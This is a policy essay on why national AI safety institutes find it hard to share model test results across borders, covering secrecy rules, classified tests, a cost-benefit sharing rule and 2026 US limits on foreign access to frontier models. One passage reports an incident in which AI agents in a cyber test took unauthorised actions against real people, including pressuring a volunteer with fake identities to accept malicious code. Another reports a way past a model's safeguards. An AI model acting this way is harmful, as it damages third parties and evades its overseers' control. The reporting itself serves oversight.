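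Many institutes may not qualify, because the permission covers "regulatory authorities of third countries", and the British, American and Japanese institutes are not regulators. The Commission might read the phrase broadly, or send the information to a regulator in the same country. But on the phrase's ordinary meaning, it is not clear that the AI Office may share a company's secrets with its closest counterparts abroad. The Office can share its own methods if they reveal nothing confidential, and the article does not affect any rights or duties authorities have to issue warnings across borders.

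The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law of July, sets further rules for investigations in which the AI Office is the sole supervisor, such as those into a chatbot that a developer has built on its own general-purpose model. Officials may use the information they collect "only for the purpose of this Regulation". They could not give a company's documents to a trade negotiator, and would have to explain how sharing them with a foreign research team served the Act.

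The Act restricts the use of information to its own purposes, but these include enforcement, so the restriction offers little reassurance to a foreign institute considering sharing its findings with the AI Office. The AI Office may disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement, and it must publish its decisions with the names of the parties, though with regard for confidential information. A company under investigation can see the file, apart from other people's business secrets and certain official material. The excluded material expressly includes the AI Office's correspondence with authorities in the member states. Letters from an American or British institute are not mentioned, so they would have to qualify as confidential on some other ground. An American institute might reasonably worry that a frank technical note about a model would be used as evidence against the company that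 provided the model.

### One test, four decisions

Suppose the American institute wants to know whether an unreleased model can help someone make a chemical weapon. The developer lends the institute a version without safeguards. A security agency supplies 100 questions, classified Secret, on steps that textbooks leave out. The testers run the model on a classified computer system so that the developer's employees cannot read the questions. The model answers 70 correctly, and the institute judges that it would substantially help a trained chemist. The Japanese institute then asks to see the model, the questions, the score and the judgement.

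The developer has to consent before anyone in Japan can use the model. The American institute has only borrowed it and cannot lend it to others, and the security agency did not make it, so it has no say as an owner. Even the developer's consent may not be enough, because the American government can cut off foreign users even when the company wants to serve them, as the export-control order of June 2026 showed.

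The institute needs the consent of the agency that wrote the questions to share them, unless the president or a statute authorises their release. The developer has no right to object. The two governments must also have suitable security arrangements, and the Japanese testers must have clearances and a need to know. The agency has a good reason to refuse even a trusted ally, since the questions show what it considers the hard parts of making the weapon.

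The score comes from both the developer's model and the agency's questions. The institute needs the developer's consent to share it if the access agreement treats results as confidential, as it probably would before release. The institute must also involve the agency, because the White House order requires people who extract or summarise classified information to carry its markings over to the new document. The number 70 on its own probably reveals nothing about chemistry, and the agency may confirm that it is unclassified. A breakdown by topic is more sensitive because it would show which steps the agency asked about. If the agency decides that the breakdown is secret, the institute needs the agency's consent as well as the developer's to share it.

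The risk judgement is the institute's own work, so its government has to approve sending it abroad. Whether anyone else must agree depends on the wording. "We are concerned about chemical risks from models due this autumn" reveals little and might need no other approval. The institute needs the developer's consent if it names the model, and the agency's consent too if it explains that the model overcame a particular obstacle in making the weapon.

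Under the order, officials should put classified details in an addendum wherever practicable, so that the rest of a report can circulate more widely. If the questions and the topic breakdown were in an addendum, the institute would need only the developer's agreement and its own government's approval to send Japan the main report. The Japanese testers would learn the score and the conclusion but could not judge the quality of the 100 questions.

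If they later wanted to show the report to the South Korean institute, they would have to go back to the Americans, who might have to ask the developer again.

### Why security expertise makes sharing harder

An institute's own staff can see whether a model has taken over a simulated network, but they will find it harder to judge whether the model's advice on a nerve agent would work. Many of the people with the expertise to judge this work for defence and intelligence agencies or in government laboratories, and much of what they know is classified.

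The American institute brought such people in through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members in November 2024 were the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The Defense Department's participants included the National Security Agency, and the Energy Department's included ten of its national laboratories. Members lend experts and equipment, develop new tests together and carry out joint risk assessments. They also red-team systems, attacking them as an adversary would. Their subjects range from nuclear, chemical and biological security to conventional military capabilities. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

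With this help, the institute can ask questions that a purely civilian body would not know to ask, and have subject experts grade the answers. Its warnings are also likely to carry more weight with other departments, because some of those departments' own experts helped write them.

When a foreign partner asks for test results, every agency that contributed a question or a technique may have to approve the release of whatever the testers derived from it. If a test combines a national laboratory's chemistry with a method from the National Security Agency, the institute may need approval from two agencies as well as the developer. Officials can also classify a collection of individually harmless facts if together they reveal something that meets the standard for classification. A table of scores for ten models on twenty weapons topics might be classified even though no single score would be.

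NIST announced the taskforce on 20 November 2024, to coincide with the Network's first meeting in San Francisco. Its aims included stopping adversaries from misusing American innovation and maintaining American leadership in AI. The institute took on domestic security partners in the same week that it promised to share results with foreign partners "as appropriate".

*AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) raised this difficulty four months before the taskforce existed. The memo reports on a small expert workshop in Oxford, held under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. It lists "classified material and information-sharing" among the main points and trade-offs that emerged about the institutes' structure and functions, alongside their ability to coordinate internationally.

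Secrecy can also hinder work within a country. The developer's engineers have to fix the flaws that testers find, and many of those engineers will not have security clearances. The White House order of June 2026 tells agencies to share assessments from their classified cyber tests with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". The passage does not mention foreign institutes.

Britain has tied its institute to the security services too. The AI Security Institute's interim director, Adam Beaumont, used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and its advisory board includes national security figures. Because GCHQ works closely with its American counterpart, these ties may make it easier for the British institute to exchange results with Washington, but they are unlikely to help much with exchanges with Kenya or Singapore.

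### Secrecy as cover for a bad test

Secrecy can hide a bad test as well as a dangerous result. If the 100 chemical weapons questions are secret, outside scientists cannot discover that 20 of them have the wrong answer marked as correct, or that the testers stopped testing the model after one afternoon. An institute that had missed a serious danger would also have a motive to keep the details secret.

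The US order on classified information, Executive Order 13526, forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to restrain competition, or to "prevent embarrassment to a person, organization, or agency". Officials who knowingly or negligently classify something in breach of the order face sanctions. Congress later passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act, which President Obama signed in October 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*.

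These safeguards are of limited use to a foreign institute. People with authorised access to a document can challenge its classification and appeal to a panel from several departments. Outsiders can request a declassification review, but they have to know what to ask for. If an official cannot set an earlier date for declassification, they normally set it ten years ahead, when the model will no longer be in use.

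The ban on classifying information to hide embarrassment does not stop a company from using a nondisclosure agreement to keep an unflattering score secret. Companies in Europe cannot simply refuse a request, but Oxford Law Blogs (2025) described trade secrecy claims as a problem for enforcing the AI Act, even though Article 78 protects genuine secrets. Araujo and colleagues also recorded the criticism that institutes' closeness to industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality. An institute that needs a company's next model has a reason not to press for publication.

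The American testing framework adds to these suspicions. Fortune reported in August 2026 that it covered closed models that were state of the art and posed national security risks. A person familiar with a briefing on the framework told the magazine that officials had not clearly defined either term. Smaller and open-source developers feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have the government's approval. They could hardly check whether the tests were fair without knowing which models qualified.

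Thurnherr defends secrecy on the grounds that companies with no legal obligation to give institutes information may stop doing so if the institutes share it too widely. An institute would struggle to replace that information, particularly if it did not know what to ask for, and would find it harder to work with the company on standards. A foreign partner would also be worse off, because the institute would have nothing left to share. The British and American institutes face this danger because they depend on companies' consent. The British institute's absence from the pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1 shows that access can end without warning, though it is not evidence that the institute had been careless with secrets.

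This argument is strongest for unreleased models and details of how they work. It is weaker where the law can compel a company to cooperate, and Thurnherr accepts that developers' goodwill would matter less if the British and American institutes gained such powers. It also assumes that the institute shares information without asking the developer. Institutes could instead negotiate permission before testing begins, since a developer that has agreed to let named partners see certain results has no reason to feel betrayed when they do.

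The argument also does not cover facts about the test itself. An institute can usually state how many questions it asked, who checked the answers and how long its staff spent on elicitation without revealing how a developer built its model. If it withholds these facts from a partner, it is probably not doing so to protect the developer's trade secrets.

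## The argument for refusing to cooperate

Even where no secrecy rule stands in the way, a state may refuse to share because it thinks sharing is a bad bargain. Bucknall and colleagues note that many experts want more international cooperation on AI safety, while others see cooperation on AI as an unacceptable risk to national security. The sceptics' argument has three premises:

1. Sharing safety work can strengthen other states or expose secrets.
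2. A state cannot recall what it has shared.
3. The safety a state gains by sharing is smaller than the loss, or it could get the same safety alone.

The conclusion is that the state should refuse. All three premises may well hold for a list of secret questions about chemical weapons, but they clearly fail for a set of rules on keeping test logs. The argument can therefore justify turning down a particular request, but it justifies refusing cooperation in general only if the premises hold for nearly everything an institute could share.

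### Four ways sharing can backfire

Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks that a government takes when it works with a rival on AI safety.

Joint safety research may also make the best models more capable. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that people prefer. The technique makes models both safer and better at their tasks. A government that wanted such an improvement for itself would regret having developed it jointly.

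Cooperation may help a rival catch up. Even if the leading state shares only safety research, the rival's staff gain knowledge, and perhaps access to computers, that they can use for other purposes.

Cooperation may also expose sensitive information about subjects other than AI. To estimate how much damage an AI-assisted cyberattack could do to a country's power grid, for instance, researchers need to know where the grid is weak.

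Finally, a partner may use the project to do harm. It could hide a backdoor in software that both sides use, or misuse equipment that the other side lent it.

Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) are less worried about helping rivals. Their paper, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, came out of a workshop that OpenAI held with a security lab at the University of California, Berkeley. They treat performance and safety as separate lines of research, so states could cooperate on security and keep their performance research to themselves. They point out that companies often publish safety research for this reason.

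Human feedback doesn't fit that view well, and neither does elicitation, because a rival can use the testers' methods to get better performance from its own models. Rules for logging tests or comparing scores are much easier to separate from performance. The premise that sharing strengthens others is therefore true of some of the institutes' work, including some of what their partners most want to see.

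### Relative gains and the security dilemma

A state can also lose from sharing when nothing leaks, if its partner gains more than it does. Political scientists call this the problem of relative gains. Joseph Grieco, in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), argued that states worry about such gaps because no world government protects them and a friend may later become an enemy. He wrote the value of a deal to a state as

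U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain and k measures how much the state minds the gap between them. Suppose a deal brings a state 2 and its partner 5. If k is 0, the state values the deal at 2 and accepts it. If k is 1, the value falls to −1 and the state refuses, although the deal would have left it better off. Grieco expected k to be low between long-standing allies and high between adversaries, but never zero.

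Robert Powell, in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), explained the worry differently. In his model, states care only about their own gains, but a state that gets ahead may be able to use its advantage to attack. Cooperation breaks down when the losses from fighting are low enough to make an attack worthwhile, because states then cannot safely let a partner gain more. If the losses would be very high, states can accept unequal gains.

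Powell's version is more useful to an institute because it focuses on what the partner could do with a particular item. A government might reasonably send Beijing a better way of comparing benchmark scores, which would be almost no use in an attack, but withhold a reliable way of making a model break into networks, which would be very useful in one.

Refusing to cooperate also has risks. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis described the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe, and those states respond in kind. The dilemma is worst when outsiders cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones and when attacking is easier than defending. Shoker and colleagues mention a case that fits this pattern. In 2021, France's Defence Ethics Committee advised continuing research into autonomy in weapons,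 partly to help France counter an enemy's autonomous weapons.

Outsiders cannot easily tell what a cyber test of an AI model is for, because a government can use the same test to learn which attacks to prepare for and which model to use in its own attacks. The National Security Agency, which has a leading role in the United States' classified tests, also gathers intelligence abroad. A Chinese official who knows only that could easily suspect that the United States is developing weapons and recommend that China do so too.

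This is one reason Shoker and colleagues favour confidence-building measures, the modest and often voluntary steps that Cold War rivals took to avoid misreading each other. Their list for AI includes crisis hotlines and sharing incident information and evaluations. They accept that states are often reluctant to join security agreements that require much transparency about their capabilities.

### A rule for deciding whether to share

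A simple rule puts these considerations together. A state should share an item when

B > pL + wA

B is what the state itself gains from sharing, such as a partner's check on its results. L is what it would lose if the item leaked, and p is the chance that sharing causes a leak. A is what the partner gains, and w is how much the state counts that gain as a loss to itself. The value of w might be 0 for a trusted ally and would be 1 for a rival whose every gain counts as an equal loss.

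Suppose B is 3, L is 20, and each recipient has a 2 percent chance of leaking the item. These figures are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Recipients | p | pL | wA | Total cost | Decision if B = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ally (w = 0) | 2% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | Share |
| Nine allies (w = 0) | about 17% | 3.3 | 0 | 3.3 | Refuse |
| One rival (w = 1, A = 4) | 2% | 0.4 | 4 | 4.4 | Refuse |

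The 17 percent comes from assuming that the nine recipients leak independently. Each keeps the secret with probability 0.98, so all nine keep it with probability 0.98⁹, or about 0.83. Nine is also the number of partners each Network member has. With eight recipients, the expected loss would be just under 3, and the state would share.

Independence is a strong assumption. If all nine recipients stored the item in the same software and could leak it only through the same flaw, p would stay at 2 percent and the state should share. If they passed it on to other agencies in their own countries, p would exceed 17 percent.

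The calculation also assumes that nine partners are worth no more to the state than one. That may be true when the state only wants a second opinion, but it is false if each partner checks a different part of the work, sends back its own results or repairs systems that the state's own citizens also use. If the first partner is worth 3 and each further partner adds 0.5, nine partners bring a benefit of 7 at a cost of 3.3. The state should then share with all nine, because its net gain is 3.7, compared with 2.6 from sharing with one ally.

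If each further partner adds only 0.1, the benefit of sharing with all nine is 3.8. Sharing with all nine still passes the test, but the net gain is only 0.5, and the state would do much better to stop at one ally. A government that asks only whether to share with everyone or no one will miss this. It needs to compare the benefit of each additional partner with the added risk, which in this example is between 0.3 and 0.4.

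Whether a state should share with its rival depends heavily on w. Grieco's formula gives the same result as the rule if w equals k/(1 + k), so a state that cares about the gap as much as its own gain (k = 1) has a w of only 0.5. For that state, the harm from sharing with the rival is 2.4, and it should share. A state should refuse once w rises above 0.65. A state with a w of 1 would never accept a gain that brought its rival a larger one.

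In some cases w may even be negative. If a rival learns how to stop its own AI agents from attacking foreign networks, other countries are safer too. The rule handles an advance in the global frontier less well, since such an advance can harm a state no matter who makes it. The simplest remedy is to subtract that harm from B.

### Secrets that a state cannot take back

A state cannot take back what it has shared. It can cut off a partner's access to a model on its own servers, but it cannot make the partner's staff forget a method. A state that withholds something can still share it later, so it has reason to wait when it is unsure how safe a partner is.

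Suppose that a partner's risk of leaking is equally likely to be 2 percent or 20 percent, and that a security inspection in three months will show which. If the benefit of sharing, B, is 3 and the loss from a leak, L, is 20, sharing now carries an expected loss of 2.2 and so yields an average net gain of 0.8. If the state waits and shares only if the inspection shows the lower risk, the average net gain is 1.3. Waiting is therefore better unless the benefit to the state falls by more than a third in those three months. The decision depends on how secure the recipient is and how quickly the information loses value.

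A serious failure at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026 provided some evidence about both. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), on 28 July the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a service that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Testers had set a hacking challenge in a simulated network for AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. They had deliberately left the agents connected to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

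The testers ran the challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used several invented identities to pressure a volunteer into approving it, but the volunteer refused. An agent also posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

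Staff stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI has found no resulting harm. No agent tried to attack the institute's own systems or break out of the sandbox, the sealed-off part of the system in which it was working.

The incident matters to a partner deciding what to send to London, because an agent that can reach both the internet and a confidential file could send the file out. AISI does not describe the incident as a leak of anyone's secrets, but it admitted that it had been slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. A partner that had judged the risk only by how carefully Britain vets its staff would have set p too low. In April, AISI had already found that an agent in one of its sandboxes could identify the institute by name, work out who was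 operating it and reconstruct part of the institute's research history.

There are also reasons not to raise p too far. One incident does not establish how often such incidents occur. The institute caught the problem itself, published its mistakes and promised tighter network controls, live monitoring and a review of past tests. On 1 October it published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported incidents of their own, so a secret that stays with the developer is also at some risk, and p should include only the risk that sharing adds.

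The best evidence on how quickly secrets become outdated comes from open-weight models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also from July 2026, compares two of these models with closed ones. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for the open models of early and mid-2025. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had used outside data to estimate a gap of four to eight months.

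If that is right, keeping a secret from a rival about what a closed model can do in cyberattacks may bring little advantage after half a year, since anyone will be able to download a similar model by then. But AISI warns that its figures cover only cyber tasks and do not show how soon open models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not tune its tests to them.

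Other secrets do not follow this timetable. Information about how to make a nerve agent remains dangerous for decades. An elicitation method may become more dangerous when open models catch up, because an attacker can then use it on a private computer where no developer is watching.

The benefits of sharing fade too. AISI describes the gap as a short period in which defenders can prepare before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. A foreign institute that hears about a new capability in the sixth month has little time left to warn hospitals and banks. In the example with nine allies, suppose six months' delay halves both the benefit and the possible loss, to 1.5 and 10. The expected loss is then 1.7, which exceeds the benefit, so the state should still refuse. Delay makes sharing more attractive only if the danger of a leak fades faster than the usefulness of the warning.

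### Can a state get the same safety alone?

The last premise is more plausible for the United States than for countries with no frontier developer of their own, which may have no result unless a partner shares one.

Even a state with its own developers cannot deal with every risk alone. In the July incident, American models running on British computers targeted people through GitHub, an American-owned platform for sharing code. AISI needed GitHub's help to remove what the agents left behind and to notify the users they had contacted. It was also working with Anthropic and OpenAI to find out what had happened. Open-weight models pose a related problem, because no state can withdraw one worldwide after a foreign company releases it.

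Bucknall and colleagues give several reasons why rivals cooperate on strategic technologies. The first is that no country can manage some risks alone. One of their examples is an agreement between the United States and China to fight money laundering through cryptocurrency. Another reason is that the leading state may benefit when its rival becomes safer.

In the early 1960s, according to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union. The designs gave the Soviet Union better control over its weapons, which also benefited Americans because an accidental Soviet explosion could have started a war. So w in the rule was probably negative. The possible loss was also small, since the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

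The two countries later worked together to check compliance with nuclear agreements. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site, and the results helped their negotiators make progress on arms control. Neither side could have gained the other's confidence in its measurements by working alone.

These cases show that states preparing to fight each other can cooperate on safety, but not how often it is wise to. Bucknall and colleagues chose them to illustrate why rivals cooperate, so they left out the occasions when a government rightly refused. AI also makes it harder to separate what is safe to share. An engineer could describe a bomb's lock without describing the bomb, but a description of how testers got a model to attack a network may contain much of what an attacker needs.

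### American and Chinese officials talk about AI

The governments of the United States and China have been discussing the risks of AI, with interruptions, since 2023, even though the argument for refusing to cooperate should be strongest between them because both want to lead in AI.

In November of that year they agreed to hold formal talks, and officials met in Geneva six months later. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest. One difficulty was that the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

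In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two governments had reached before the latest round of talks. The Geneva channel did not continue after the American administration changed.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in May 2026 and agreed to start government talks (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). After their Washington summit in September, they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear which incidents would justify using the channel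 or what each side would have to tell the other.

The White House said that the US and China had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese announcement still uses the term "AI". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements.

In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be closer to the institutes' own work. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

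EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination on safety and Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI. The next day Bessent announced that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI, and he insisted that this had nothing to do with competition. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips earlier that week.

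American officials seem to be applying something like the sharing rule. A warning about a runaway agent gives China little to use against the United States, and a warning from China might spare Americans an attack. Advanced chips would strengthen China directly, so Washington restricts them. The agreements announced so far provide for talks and alerts but do not require either side to hand over a model or a test result. They are evidence against refusing all contact with a rival, but not yet evidence that rivals can safely share what institutes learn from their tests.

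### Britain's refusal in Paris

Governments also refuse to cooperate for reasons largely unrelated to leaks or rivals. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, France and India, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but Britain and the United States did not. In his speech at the summit, the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation.

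The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration. It objected that the document lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions AI raises for national security. Some critics of the decision suspected that Britain was following Washington, which Downing Street denied.

The declaration did not require Britain to disclose anything, so neither the risk of a leak nor a partner's gain can explain its refusal to sign. Britain said the text would achieve too little, which means a small B in the sharing rule. It signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit.

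## The United States and access to frontier models in 2026

In 2026 the American government twice acted to limit foreign testers' access to American companies' models. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from two Anthropic models for 18 days. In September the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British institute until American officials had tested them, and it seems to have dropped the request in October. Anthropic's public statements cover most of the June dispute, but almost everything known about the September request comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously.

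### The June directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to some members of Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected companies and agencies use Mythos models to find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

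The White House already had security concerns about Glasswing. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported in May that the White House opposed a plan to open the earlier Mythos Preview to 120 companies instead of about 50. By the time Mythos 5 came out, Anthropic had announced that it was adding about 150 organisations, according to a notice on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page.

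At 5.21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive. It barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from accessing either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The main source for the directive's contents is Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night. The Commerce Department did not immediately answer questions, according to an Associated Press story in ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), but the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that an American official confirmed the directive.

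Earlier American export controls on AI covered chips and other hardware. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, called the block on foreign access the first such control to target specific models.

The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Foreign cyber defenders lost access along with ordinary customers. The ban's terms also covered the British institute's testers, who had spent part of the previous weeks attacking Fable 5's safeguards at Anthropic's invitation.

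The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It later identified the source as a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got the model to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, pointed instead to a method that a well-known figure had posted on X on 10 June. Although Anthropic's version is a company's account of the government's reasons, it is probably the better one, since the company spent two weeks going through the evidence with officials.

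Anthropic obeyed but objected. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. The company argued that applying this standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to do so through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

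If those tests were sound, foreigners could get the same help elsewhere, so the directive removed a commercial product but not the ability that worried officials. Officials might reply that the gap in the safeguards mattered more than the particular vulnerabilities, because someone who had found one way past the safeguards might find another that gave access to much more of what Mythos 5 could do. Anthropic itself expected that somebody would eventually find a method that worked across many kinds of attack, though nobody had yet.

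### How access came back

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5, but only to a set of American organisations. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign members of Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos 5. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government about them, although export controls no longer prevented their access.

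The department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless requests. The company promised the American government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for their work. It also promised to tell officials promptly about serious ways around its safeguards. The American institute therefore had better access after the dispute than before it, but the commitments included nothing for foreign institutes.

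OpenAI came under similar pressure without a legal order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the company was planning a restricted launch at the government's request. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote in a staff memo obtained by The Information that this was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners.

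In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now deciding which organisations could join Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent. The White House answered that participation was voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. If CNBC's sources were right, Washington gave up its formal control over Mythos 5 on 30 June but kept an informal say over who could use the least restricted models, which institutes most need for testing.

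The short notice caused further problems. A start-up called Legion sued on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access to the models, according to SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*. Fiona Phillips, a technology lawyer, told the magazine that chip controls generally set out restrictions in advance, so businesses can write their contracts around them. Anthropic's customers had no chance to do this, and an institute halfway through a test would not have one either.

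### Mythos 5.1 and the request in September

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as the same model with different safeguards, stronger at cyber tasks than any the company had released before. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 was open to everyone and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners. According to Anthropic's announcement, those partners were all American organisations for the time being.

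The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had not let the British institute test Mythos 5.1 before launch, although comparable American organisations had received it. Anthropic did not publicly explain why. According to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the decision had caused concern in the British government and the institute. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies, which they thought were aligning themselves with the Trump administration.

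After the launch, British testers could still study the model through Fable 5.1, but they would have learned much less. Anthropic had set Fable 5.1's filters to block some harmless requests as well as dangerous ones. If Fable 5.1 stopped partway through a simulated attack, the testers could not easily tell whether the model had reached the limit of its ability or a filter had blocked it.

At about the same time, OpenAI was cooperating with the institute as usual. A spokesperson for the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government's work, told Kelly that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra "only last week", before its public release. The spokesperson did not criticise Anthropic and said the institute was still working closely with the company. The British position was that AI risks cross borders and that "no country can tackle them alone".

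On 24 September, Politico reported a possible reason for Anthropic's decision. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security, had asked both companies not to give new models to the British institute until the American government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, summarises Politico's interview with an unnamed senior administration official, who said that these were American companies and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". The aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models.

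A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic would not discuss the request with Politico, OpenAI would not discuss it with Bloomberg, and the White House did not respond to either outlet. Many other outlets repeated Politico's account, including Reuters in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The evidence for the request therefore comes from unnamed officials. It is fairly good for anonymous testimony, since officials from both governments gave compatible accounts, but neither government has published the request.

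The official's claim about "every new frontier model" is hard to reconcile with the British tests of GPT-6 Astra. American testers may have finished with that model first, in which case the policy would have allowed OpenAI to share it. Or the policy may have been newer and less consistent than the official suggested. Anthropic may also have had its own reasons for caution after losing two models in June. Politico reported that the company appeared to have complied with the request, but it is unclear whether the office had made it by 1 September, when Mythos 5.1 came out.

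Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, interpreted the request as covering Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. If so, the institute lost its chance to warn the developers and the British government before the launch. President Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations in New York on the same day, and the request was in the news two days later.

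### The reversal in October

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give Britain early access. Reuters relayed the report in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), but received no immediate response from representatives of Trump, OpenAI or Anthropic, so the reversal has weaker support than the request, which a British official had confirmed. Reuters read the reversal as a sign of a softer American attitude to international work on AI safety. On 9 October, Trump's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

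The AI Security Institute's own work is better evidence that British testing has continued. On 1 December it published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The testers built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Makers of such exercises often plant a way in, but the testers had the network's design reviewed for security instead. Both models found a way through the network, which the institute calls its hardest exercise of this kind so far. The testers worked with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, which ordinary customers cannot arrange, so OpenAI was evidently still giving the institute special access. It is unclear whether the institute had GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release.

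The institute's access to Anthropic's models is less certain. It may have tested Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 or the later Mythos 5.2 without publishing anything, or it may still be waiting for access. When the Financial Times story appeared, The Next Web suggested that Mythos 5.1 would look like an exception if the institute received Anthropic's next frontier model before release. The public evidence does not yet show whether that happened.

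### Europe's wait for Mythos 5

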